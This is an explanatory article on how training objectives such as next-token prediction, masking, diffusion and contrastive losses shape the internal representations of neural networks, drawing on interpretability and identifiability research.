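# How Training Objectives Shape the Internal Representations of Neural Networks

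## What is a training objective, and how can its effect on a network be isolated?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to raise or lower one quantity, the training objective, which is computed on example after example. An objective that training lowers is usually called a loss. For most language models, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Other networks learn by filling in hidden words, removing noise from pictures, matching two versions of one input, or earning reward.

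A neural network's inner workings form during training rather than being written by hand, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out what they are. The field has learned a good deal about language models, but mostly about those that generate text from left to right. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) observes that research on large language models deals almost exclusively with such models. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) calls the field's main tool for extracting readable features standard for them, and describes the interpretability of diffusion language models as still limited. So when researchers find that a model encodes grammatical number in a certain way, the finding may apply to networks that learn from text in general, or only to those trained on next-token prediction. Finding out which requires comparing networks that differ in their objective and in as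 little else as possible.

### The objectives and their losses

Write a text as a sequence of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and let p(a | b) stand for the probability that the network gives to a when it sees b. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Its loss is the next-token cross-entropy:

L = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

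A masked language model such as BERT sees a text with some tokens blanked out and has to restore them from both sides. If M is the set of blanked positions, the loss is

L = − Σ (i in M) log p(xᵢ | the text with M blanked out)

In masked language modeling, the share of tokens blanked out is fixed in advance, at about 15% in BERT. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2025) tested rates from 20% to 50% and found no single best one. Next-token prediction is a special case of this task in which the blanks cover everything to the right of the visible text (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

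Masked diffusion models drop the fixed rate. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model called LLaDA by drawing a rate t at random between 0 and 1 for each text and blanking every token with probability t. With E for the average over these random draws, the loss is

L = − E[ (1/t) · Σ (i blanked) log p(xᵢ | the text with its blanks) ]

At masking rate t, a text of length n has about t·n blanks, so dividing the loss by t stops lightly masked texts from counting for less than heavily masked ones. This difference from BERT makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the whole text. The trained network can therefore generate text by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several steps.

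*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loss is equivalent to the next-token loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens. A perfect model would reach the same loss in every order, equal to the entropy of the text, so gaps in loss between left-to-right and any-order training in practice reflect how hard each is to learn.

Images call for continuous denoising. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mix an image x₀ with random noise ε and train the network to estimate the noise:

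L = E ‖ε − ε̂(√a · x₀ + √(1−a) · ε, t)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate, the double bars give a squared distance, and a shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t runs from 1 to 1,000. The noisy image and the noise together determine the clean image, x₀, so *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats predicting the noise and predicting x₀ as equivalent. The choice can still affect training, and Ho and colleagues got worse images in early experiments when they predicted x₀.

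Contrastive learning reconstructs nothing. The network turns each item into a vector, and the loss rewards it for picking out the second view of the same item from a line-up of N candidates. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named this loss InfoNCE. In the form that Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, use for sentences, it reads

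L = − log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ)/τ) ]

where h is the item's vector, h⁺ its second view, h₁ to h_N the candidates (h⁺ among them), sim the cosine similarity, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. Lowering the loss raises a floor under the information that the two views share, and that floor can never exceed log N. Whatever appears in only one view earns nothing.

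Latent prediction sits between filling in and matching. The network predicts its own representation of a missing part of the input. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the loss compactly:

L = ‖pred(z_context) − stop(z_target)‖²

The vectors z are representations, pred is a small prediction network, and stop means that training does not adjust the target through this term. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which typically predicts four blocks of a picture from one larger block. A second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first encoder's weights, produces the target representations. Without some asymmetry of this kind, the network could reach zero loss by giving every input the same representation, a failure called collapse.

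Latent prediction is harder with text. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) argue that a gap in a sentence often has several good completions whose representations need not lie near a common centre, but squared error pulls the prediction towards a single point. In matched experiments on images and text, they traced the failure from scattered targets through unstable training to degenerate representations. The failure recurred across five data seeds.

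Reinforcement learning, finally, maximises expected reward:

J = E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from the network's own outputs

R scores an output or a course of action. The formula contains no correct answer to copy, and the training data change as the network's behaviour changes. Developers mostly apply this objective to language models in post-training, after extensive training on next-token prediction, so its effect is hard to observe alone.

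### One sentence under four losses

*Foundations of Large Language Models* uses the proverb "the early bird catches the worm" as an example. Here, each of its six words counts as one token.

| Loss | What the network sees | What it must output | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | the early bird | Probabilities for the next word (answer: "catches") | The left side only: "bird" is singular, so "catches" beats "catch" |
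| Masked | the early ____ catches the worm | Probabilities for the blank (answer: "bird") | Both sides; "worm" gives a strong hint |
| Masked diffusion, t = 0.5 | the ____ ____ catches the ____ | Probabilities for three blanks, each weighted by 2 | Whichever words are left, on either side |
| Masked diffusion, t = 0.9 | ____ ____ ____ catches ____ ____ | Probabilities for five blanks, each weighted by about 1.1 | Little beyond word frequency and what tends to surround a verb |
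| Contrastive | The whole sentence, twice, among other sentences | A vector closer to its twin than to the rest | Anything that sets this sentence apart from the others |

The table shows one prediction for the next-token loss, but in a single pass the model also predicts "early" from "the", "bird" from "the early", and so on to the end. The masked model learns from only one prediction in a pass over the same text, but it can use the later word "worm" to predict "bird", which the autoregressive model cannot do.

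For the contrastive row, Gao and colleagues obtain the two views through dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the same words produce two slightly different vectors. What a contrastive loss teaches depends heavily on the other items in the batch. Suppose the sentence's two vectors have a similarity of 0.9, and its similarity to each of two other sentences is 0.4, with τ at 0.1. The loss is then 0.013, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the other sentences are about trains and taxes, the network can reach that loss with only a rough sense of topic. If one of them is "the early worm catches the bird", word order starts to matter.

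### Tools for looking inside

A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer and position. Most comparisons between networks compare these vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

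A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. A linear probe's score needs to be compared with its score on an untrained network and with the score of a nonlinear probe. Van den Oord and colleagues made both comparisons for a contrastive speech network. A linear probe identified the correct speech sound, out of 41, 64.6% of the time. The same probe scored 27.6% on an untrained network with random weights, so part of the score did not come from the training objective. A probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the trained network, so the network held information the linear probe could not read.

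A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has its own loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction and h holds the coefficients on the dictionary entries. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes nonzero coefficients in proportion to their size, which encourages the autoencoder to use few entries. Researchers then treat the entries as candidate features, often interpreting them by looking at the texts that activate them.

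A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

A similarity measure scores how alike two networks' representations of the same inputs are, but the score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two language models with different architectures, Pythia, which is a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), and Mamba. For every Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average best correlation was 0.681. Two Pythia models with different random seeds scored 0.725, and two sets of autoencoders trained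 on the same Pythia model scored only 0.806. Most of the gap between 0.681 and 1 is therefore not due to architecture. A claim that an objective changes a network's features needs the same kind of baseline. The choice of measure also matters for latent prediction. *Social-JEPA* shows that, at zero loss, any invertible linear transformation of the representation does equally well, so a measure that compares coordinates one by one would report differences between two such networks even when they don't differ in substance.

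Researchers use these tools to test the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits from similar data or tasks. *Towards Universality* distinguishes universality across training settings, model sizes, architectures, and languages or modalities. The objective is one of the training settings. Pythia and Mamba are both trained to predict the next token, so their similarity doesn't show whether networks trained on different objectives would also be similar. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the stronger claim that networks converge on one shared representation. Alignment researchers rely on universality when they expect a method for reading one model's internals to work on the next model.

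### What else differs between two models

Nie and colleagues compared their LLaDA 8B with Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B. The two scored about the same on the knowledge test MMLU (65.9 and 65.4). But LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA3 on 15 trillion, from different collections of text. Their tokenizers also differed, so the two networks do not always split a sentence into the same tokens, and there may be no shared position at which to compare activations. LLaDA also had more parameters in its attention layers and fewer in its other layers. Because of these differences, neither the similar MMLU scores nor LLaDA's lower score on another test, BBH (49.8 against 57.6), can be attributed to the objective.

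Even experiments designed to isolate the objective can leave other differences between models. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained two small models on the same children's stories for the same number of steps, and describes the generation paradigm as the only variable. But the diffusion model has 31.6% more parameters and an extra module that receives the noise level, its loss omits the 1/t weight, and each model was trained with only one random seed. Vicentino notes that the best validation losses, 1.589 for the autoregressive model and 3.412 for the diffusion model, cannot be compared because they score different tasks. Models trained on the same data can also receive different amounts of feedback. In *CM3*, Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out that BERT-style masked models predict roughly 15% of the tokens they read, while autoregressive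 models predict all of them.

The attention mask is the hardest confound to remove. Attention is the operation by which a Transformer moves information between positions, and the mask determines which positions may draw on which. Autoregressive models use a causal mask, which blocks each position from drawing on later ones, because otherwise the network could look up the token it is supposed to predict. Masked models normally use attention in both directions. If a masked model represents "bird" differently from an autoregressive one, the difference may come from the loss or from the masked model's access to a later word such as "worm".

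A training objective can be separated from the attention pattern it is usually paired with. *WeDLM* (2025) argues that filling in blanks does not in itself require two-sided attention, since a causal model can do it if every blank has access to all the visible words. CM3 had already moved masked spans to the end of the document, where a left-to-right model reaches them after reading the text on both sides of the gap.

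Xue and colleagues tested the effects of the objective and the attention mask separately. They first held the architecture and the causal mask constant and varied only the order of prediction. The any-order model learned more slowly than the left-to-right one. So did a model trained on a single random order, which suggests that the slowdown comes partly from the order itself and not just from having many orders to learn. They then held the any-order objective constant and compared causal with two-sided attention. The causal version predicted text less well. A causal network receives a different input when the same visible words are reordered, so a six-word sentence gives it 1,956 distinct prediction problems, compared with 192 for the two-sided network. Averaging the causal model's predictions over shuffled contexts closed the gap. The objective and the mask therefore each affect how well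 a model predicts text, at least in models of up to about 350 million parameters. Xue and colleagues did not examine the models' features or circuits.

### Which comparisons deserve most weight

Matched pairs of models trained from scratch give the strongest evidence. Weller and colleagues built such pairs, the Ettin suite, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same data and recipe for both models and up to 2 trillion training tokens. They also released more than 200 intermediate checkpoints, so others can track when a difference appears. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, all on the same sequence of samples. In both projects, the attention mask still changes along with the objective. In the second, every model also uses two-sided attention during the final fine-tuning for each task, so the purely autoregressive models are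 evaluated with a mask that wasn't used in their pretraining. A pair that also shares its mask, as in the work of Xue and colleagues, is better still, though the models in such pairs have so far been small.

Another method is to convert a trained model to a new objective. The models being compared then share a data history, tokenizer and starting weights, and conversion takes far less compute than training from scratch. However, the converted model inherits features from its earlier training. A feature that remains after conversion may be one that the new objective requires, or one that the new training has not yet removed.

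How much of the first objective's effect wears away probably depends on how long the model trains on the second, relative to the first. Weller and colleagues trained finished models on the opposite objective for up to 50 billion tokens, and the converted models did not catch up with those trained on that objective from the start. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a masked model with 400 million parameters beat a converted autoregressive model with 1 billion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that masked training improved an autoregressive model more than it improved one trained with masking from the start. Their longest conversion also used about 50 billion tokens, but it followed only 100 billion tokens of pretraining, compared with about 2 trillion for Weller's models. The two projects also asked somewhat different questions, so their results do not necessarily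 conflict. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reviews this work and notes that none of it analyses why switching helps when it does.

Conversions tend to change the attention mask too. *UNIFUSION* (2026) unblocks a growing random share of the masked connections at each update until attention is fully bidirectional. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) keeps the causal mask on the prompt and lifts it only for the text to be generated, on the theory that this protects what the original weights compute. It compares this hybrid with uniform bidirectional attention, starting both versions from the same weights, and does not show whether the hybrid would help a model trained from scratch.

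Comparisons of off-the-shelf models rank last because every confound is present at once. They are also the easiest to run on large models, and much work on diffusion language models relies on them. DLM-Scope, for instance, compares LLaDA with LLaMA3. These comparisons are more informative when they find similarities. If two models with different objectives, tokenizers and data share a circuit, that circuit does not require either objective in particular. If only one model has the circuit, the reason may be a difference other than the objective.

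## What does theory say an objective forces a network to represent?

Most losses depend on a network only through its outputs, so they constrain its internals indirectly. A loss requires a piece of information if no network can reach the minimum without it. For example, to predict "catches" rather than "catch" in "The early bird catches the worm", a next-token model has to represent that "bird" is singular. A loss permits information that makes no difference to the outputs. The model's next-token loss can be the same whether or not it represents that "early" has five letters. We can infer little about what a trained network will contain from what its loss permits. In a Transformer, for instance, the loss on later tokens also shapes earlier positions, which can produce features there that aren't needed to predict the next token.

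Some losses also penalize a network for keeping certain information. Next-token and masked losses rarely do this, because the final layer can ignore information that doesn't help prediction. A contrastive loss compares the representations themselves, so everything in them affects the loss. Information that differs between two views of the same input pushes their representations apart, which increases the loss.

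### How contrastive training loses colour

Suppose a network has to match two views of a photographed car, and the only other candidate is a photographed van. An augmentation, meaning a random alteration of each view, first paints each vehicle red or yellow with equal probability. Suppose also that half of the squared length of the network's vector encodes shape and the other half encodes colour, so a matching shape adds 0.5 to the cosine similarity, as does a matching colour. With the temperature τ set to 0.5, the InfoNCE loss depends on which views are painted the same colour.

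| Whose colour matches the first view? | Similarity to second view | Similarity to van | Loss | Loss with shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second view only | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Van only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.36 when the network encodes colour and 0.13 when it doesn't. Any weight on colour raises the average loss. If we remove the painting and replace the van with a second car of the same shape in the other colour, a network that encodes only shape does no better than chance, with a loss of 0.69, while the network that also encodes colour has a loss of 0.31.

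Experiments on real images show the same tendency. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) varied the strength of colour jitter, an augmentation that shifts hue and brightness, and estimated how much information the trained representation contained about an image's colour histogram. Representations trained with stronger jitter contained less of this information. The training method was SimSiam, which, as *Planckian Jitter* (2022) points out, pulls views of the same image together but has no term that pushes different images apart. Matching views is therefore enough to cause the loss of colour information.

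Whether that loss matters depends on the later task. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives distinguishing red cars from yellow ones as an example of a task that suffers. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that colour jitter helps with most categories of the ImageNet photo collection but harms the representation of flowers, while adding rotation has the opposite effect. To avoid this loss, Xiao and colleagues trained several output spaces on one shared network, each invariant to all but one augmentation.

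However, invariance may not fully explain why augmentations work. *Feature Dropout* (2022) observes that anyone who wanted complete invariance to colour could convert every image to greyscale. Practitioners don't, because many tasks need colour. The argument from the loss describes how training tends to change a network, but a real network may stop well short of the minimum.

### When contrastive training recovers the factors behind the data

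Theory also gives conditions under which a contrastive network keeps everything that matters. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, suppose that hidden factors z, such as an object's position and lighting, produce each image through an unknown function g. They make these assumptions:

- g never turns two different settings of the factors into the same image.
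- The factors lie on a sphere, with every point equally likely.
- The factors z̃ of the second view scatter around those of the first, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃).
- The network is flexible enough to match that distribution, and it reaches the minimum of the loss with an unlimited number of other candidates.

The trained encoder f then satisfies f(g(z)) = c·A·z, where c is a constant and A is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it recovers the factors up to a choice of axes. The proof shows that the loss becomes a cross-entropy between the true distribution of second views and the one implied by the network's similarities. At the minimum the two distributions match, so the network preserves the dot product between any two settings of the factors. Apart from the constant scale, only a rotation or reflection does that on a sphere.

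This is consistent with the colour example, where random repainting leaves the two views with no shared information about colour. The scatter assumption excludes that case because it uses a single κ for every direction, which means the two views always share some information about every factor.

To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues passed ten known factors through a random nonlinear network, trained a contrastive encoder on the output, and fitted a linear regression from the encoder's representation to the factors. The regression explained 99.4% of the variance when the assumptions held and between 98.1% and 99.9% in eleven settings that violated at least one of them, while a regression on the raw observations explained 62% to 68%. The encoder recovered each factor in its own coordinate less reliably, with scores as low as 44%. Recovery also failed when the factors varied less across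 the whole dataset than between two views of one image, because a true pair is then no more alike than a random one.

### Why equal outputs imply a linear map

The theorem belongs to the study of identifiability, which asks how far a model's outputs determine what is inside it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, dropped the assumptions about hidden factors and compared two networks with each other. Their result covers any model of the form

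p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ (over y′) exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the vector the network computes for the input x just before its output layer, and g(y) is the vector for a possible answer y. In a language model, x is the visible text and y is a token. GPT-2, BERT, ordinary image classifiers and van den Oord's contrastive networks all fit this form.

Suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same width M and give the same probabilities for every x and y. For any two tokens a and b, the ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x) is then the same in both models. The sum in the denominator cancels out of the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

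(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

This is one linear equation in the coordinates of f(x) and f′(x). Repeating it for M different pairs of tokens gives M equations. Stack the difference vectors as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′:

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

If L has an inverse, then

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

L and L′ depend only on the tokens, so the same A works for every input. If L′ also has an inverse, so does A. The diversity condition requires the matrices to have inverses, which means the vocabulary must contain M token pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent. This is easy to meet for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and, in its smallest version, a width of 768.

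The outputs can determine the representations only up to an invertible linear map A. For example, tripling the first coordinate of every f(x) and dividing the first coordinate of every g(y) by three leaves all probabilities unchanged. A linear probe on one model therefore has an exact counterpart in the other, but distances, angles and individual neurons need not correspond. Sparse autoencoders are more sensitive to this change than linear probes, because their loss measures squared distance, which A can alter.

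More data doesn't necessarily determine which A a network learns. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. Without regularisation, distances did not agree in any of 48 pairs of training runs at any finite sample size tested. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, distances agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upward.

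*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. It showed that two next-token predictors have identical outputs exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the token scores. The loss does not constrain how the remaining parts differ.

The title refers to linear properties. For example, a linear probe on one model's representation of a text might predict whether the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" If the directions involved lie within the part of the representation that affects the scores, either all models with the same outputs have this property or none do. The theorem explains why equivalent models share a linear feature, but not why the feature is linear.

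All these results concern the last representation before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much closer to being linearly related across models than three earlier layers were. No theorem of this kind applies to circuits inside the network, such as induction circuits.

### Outputs that are close but not equal

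Two separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs. Marconato and colleagues add that a softmax gives every text some probability, while real data gives many texts none, so a softmax model may be unable to match the data exactly. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if networks with nearly equal outputs also have representations that are nearly linearly related.

Two models with nearly the same output probabilities need not have similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra cross-entropy loss from using one model's probabilities in place of another's. They built a pair of models in which each input's vector points towards its most likely token. The second model has the same arrangement as the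 first, but with the tokens' positions shuffled so that different tokens are neighbours. Lengthening the token vectors shrinks the probabilities of all but the most likely token towards zero, along with their contribution to the divergence. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when a linear map connects two representations, stayed at or below 0.001.

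That pair is artificial, but Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar shuffling in image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in a retrained copy. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the representations had only two dimensions and the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which is not small. In simpler synthetic tasks, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the representations of large models may differ less than the worst case suggests.

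A later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identified a measure of closeness that does work. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough on average, their representations must be close to linearly related. KL divergence also limits the distance between logits, but very loosely:

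(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

where τ is a floor under every probability that either model assigns. For a floor of one in a billion, the factor in front of the divergence is about 1.7 trillion. The practical effect showed up in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". Students trained on KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to match logits kept more of them. Ordinary pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which controls the same loose quantity.

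### Prediction as shared information

Another line of theory puts masked, autoregressive and contrastive training in one framework. The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

The mutual information between A and B is H(B) − H(B | A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a missing word could be any of eight equally likely words, and its context narrows the choice to two equally likely ones, the context supplies two bits of information. H(B) depends only on the data, and the average cross-entropy of a model that predicts B from A can never fall below H(B | A). Lowering the cross-entropy therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on the mutual information.

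*A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT's masked loss is a form of InfoNCE in which one view is the sentence with a gap, the other is the missing word, and the candidates are the whole vocabulary. In Skip-gram, an early word-vector method, the two views are a word and one of its neighbours. In XLNet, which predicts words in random orders, they are a word and the words that come before it in the chosen order. Kong and colleagues also note that GPT-2's loss fits the same pattern.

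In this framework, objectives differ mainly in the views they use. A language model's target is the original token, so training rewards any information in the context that helps predict it. In the painted-car example, the augmentation removes the colour from both views, so the network cannot use it.

The framework is much less informative about how a network encodes what it keeps. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible re-encoding, so a scrambled code can have as much of it as one that a linear probe can read. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite evidence that optimising a tighter bound on mutual information can produce worse representations, which makes it doubtful that mutual information explains why contrastive learning works.

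### Learning from examples in the prompt

Theory can also compare what two objectives let a network do. In-context learning is the ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Researchers have mostly analysed it in autoregressive models, but *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to masked ones.

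Liu and colleagues compare masked and autoregressive objectives by treating a task as a source of question-and-answer pairs and giving both objectives the same class of predictors. With ten pairs, the masked objective predicts each answer from the other nine pairs. The autoregressive objective predicts each answer from the pairs before it, so its context grows from one pair to nine and averages five. They bound the excess risk, the gap between a trained predictor's error and the lowest error possible within the class. As the numbers of tasks and examples grow, the bounds for the two objectives shrink at the same rate, provided that small changes in the examples cause only small changes in the prediction. In experiments on learning simple functions, a masked model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style one.

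These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the objectives perform equally well. The analysis also simplifies real language models by leaving out word order and turning each question-and-answer pair into a single token. It suggests that in-context learning does not depend on left-to-right training, but it doesn't show whether the two kinds of model would use the same circuit.

### From one objective to another

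Roeder's model family includes both BERT and GPT-2, but the theorem implies nothing about how their representations are related. It applies only when two models give the same probabilities for the same input. BERT also uses the words to the right of a gap, so its probabilities would differ from GPT-2's even if both models were perfect.

Masked diffusion is a partial exception. When all the blanks come at the end of the text, a perfect diffusion model's prediction for the first blank matches a perfect autoregressive model's prediction for the next token, provided that the number of blanks carries no information about that token. Marconato's result would then connect the two models' final representations, but only for such inputs and only if both models were perfect.

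Shi and colleagues proved a result that holds across two objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, another loss that pulls matching pairs together. In an idealised model with a finite set of inputs and enough data, both learners put the distances between inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. If D is a squared distance under InfoNCE and t is the InfoNCE temperature (τ in the car example), the corresponding squared distance under the spectral contrastive loss is 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)). At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2.2. In simulations with up to 268 million examples, no pair of learners produced the same full order, but 94 of 96 pairs did at 17 billion. Several of the theorem's predictions failed in trained image networks, which fall outside its assumptions.

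Theory therefore predicts that the last-layer representations of two networks will agree up to a linear map when the networks share an objective and a data distribution and their logits nearly match. It gives no general guarantee for networks trained on different objectives.

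## Do masked and left-to-right language models learn different things about language?

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) ran an early controlled test of how much language models differ when they are trained on the same text with different objectives. They trained six-layer Transformers, tiny by today's standards, on the same English sentences and from the same starting weights. Each model had one of three objectives: predicting the next token, restoring masked tokens as BERT does, or translating into German. For translation, they examined only the encoder, the half of the network that reads the English. The findings held when they repeated the work with other random seeds, with French in place of German, and with between 2.5 million and 38 million sentence pairs.

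One study compared the representations of masked, left-to-right and translation models layer by layer, using a form of canonical correlation on the tokens of 5,000 sentences. Models with different objectives differed much more than models that differed only in their random seed. The masked and translation models were more similar to each other than to the left-to-right model.

Voita and colleagues suggest two reasons for this grouping. The masked and translation models can both use the whole sentence, while the left-to-right model can use only earlier words. Both also have to restore or translate the current token, while the left-to-right model has to predict the next one. The first reason concerns the attention mask and only the second concerns the loss, but the experiment does not separate the two.

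### What happens to a word as it moves up the layers

Voita and colleagues estimated how much information a token's representation carries about the token's identity at each layer. They grouped the representations of 5 million token occurrences into 10,000 clusters, then computed the mutual information between cluster and token. This information fell from layer to layer in the left-to-right model and fell less sharply in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first, then rose again in the top two layers.

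The training losses explain these curves fairly well. In "the early bird catches the worm", the left-to-right model's vector at "bird" has to become a prediction of "catches". The vector needs to distinguish "bird" from "robin" only if the difference helps predict the next word or a later one, so the model can discard much of the information about the current word's identity.

The masked model predicts each word at that word's own position. BERT masks 80% of the tokens it selects for prediction, replaces 10% with random words and leaves 10% unchanged. When a selected position shows a word, that word is therefore correct only about half the time. To predict well, the model has to weigh the visible word against the context. Voita and colleagues describe the lower layers as encoding context and the upper layers as reconstructing the token. Although a whole layer cannot regain information that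 it has lost, a single position can recover it from its neighbours. In positions where a random word had replaced the original, information about the visible word fell with depth while information about the original rose.

Information about context changed in a similar way. In the left-to-right model, information about the previous word's identity faded as information about the next word's identity formed. The same happened with grammatical information. A CCG supertag labels the phrases a word combines with on its left and right. The model first built up information about the left part of the label, then lost it as information about the right part appeared. In the masked model, information about neighbouring words peaked at the second layer.

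At least one difference came from the masked model's corrupted input rather than its prediction target. Rare words had an extreme influence on the representations of other words in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the left-to-right model. The masked model's lower layers did not show this. When Voita and colleagues retrained the other two models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared.

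### Similar probing scores from very different objectives

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, found much smaller differences than they expected in what models encode about grammar. They trained BERT on 2.7 billion tokens with each of five objectives, two of which they considered linguistic. None was left-to-right, so their results do not directly contradict Voita's.

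For each model, they trained probes on nine properties of sentences, using 100,000 examples per property. Each probe was a small nonlinear network that read the vector at a special token marking the start of the sentence. The table gives results for three of the nine properties and the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which they fine-tuned the models. The untrained scores come from earlier work by other researchers.

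| Objective | What the network predicts | GLUE | Is the subject plural? | Did two neighbouring words swap? | Is one word a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | The hidden word | 79.8 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 61.7 |
| Manipulated words | Which words are shuffled or random | 79.8 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 59.6 |
| First character | The hidden word's first character | 76.7 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 56.5 |
| Character codes | The sum of the hidden word's character codes, modulo 5 | 75.2 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 54.0 |
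| Random labels | A random number from 0 to 4 | 56.4 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 50.4 |
| None (untrained) | – | – | 67.4 | 50.1 | 50.6 |

Alajrami and Aletras found that a model trained to predict sums of character codes did slightly better on grammatical number than one trained to predict words. They conclude that data and model size may matter more than the training objective, and that models may learn mainly which words occur together.

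Another possibility is that almost any objective of this kind teaches syntax. The label in the character-code task depends on the hidden word, even though the task looks meaningless. The codes of "catch" add up to 515, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 5, and those of "catches" add up to 731, which leaves 1. In "the early bird ____ the worm", a network that represents "bird" as singular will therefore predict the label better than one that doesn't. The task rewards much of the same knowledge as ordinary masking, but its signal is coarser. Of the five objectives, only random labels give the network nothing to learn about language.

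The random-label results are also the best reason to distrust the probes. In a smaller, eight-layer version of BERT, the random-label model scored 84.3% on whether the subject was singular or plural, compared with 86.7% for the masked-word model. On the same test for the object, it had the highest score of the five models, 85.7%. Random labels cannot have taught it grammatical number. More likely, the probe learned the property itself from whatever word information remained in the network's representations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of probing, since scores can reflect the design of the probe rather than the model. It proposes instead reconstructing a representation from several properties at once to measure how much of its variation each explains.

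Comparing only each model's best layer also hides differences. If grammatical number is easiest to read at layer 4 in one model and at layer 10 in another, both can get the same score. The differences Voita found were largely of this kind.

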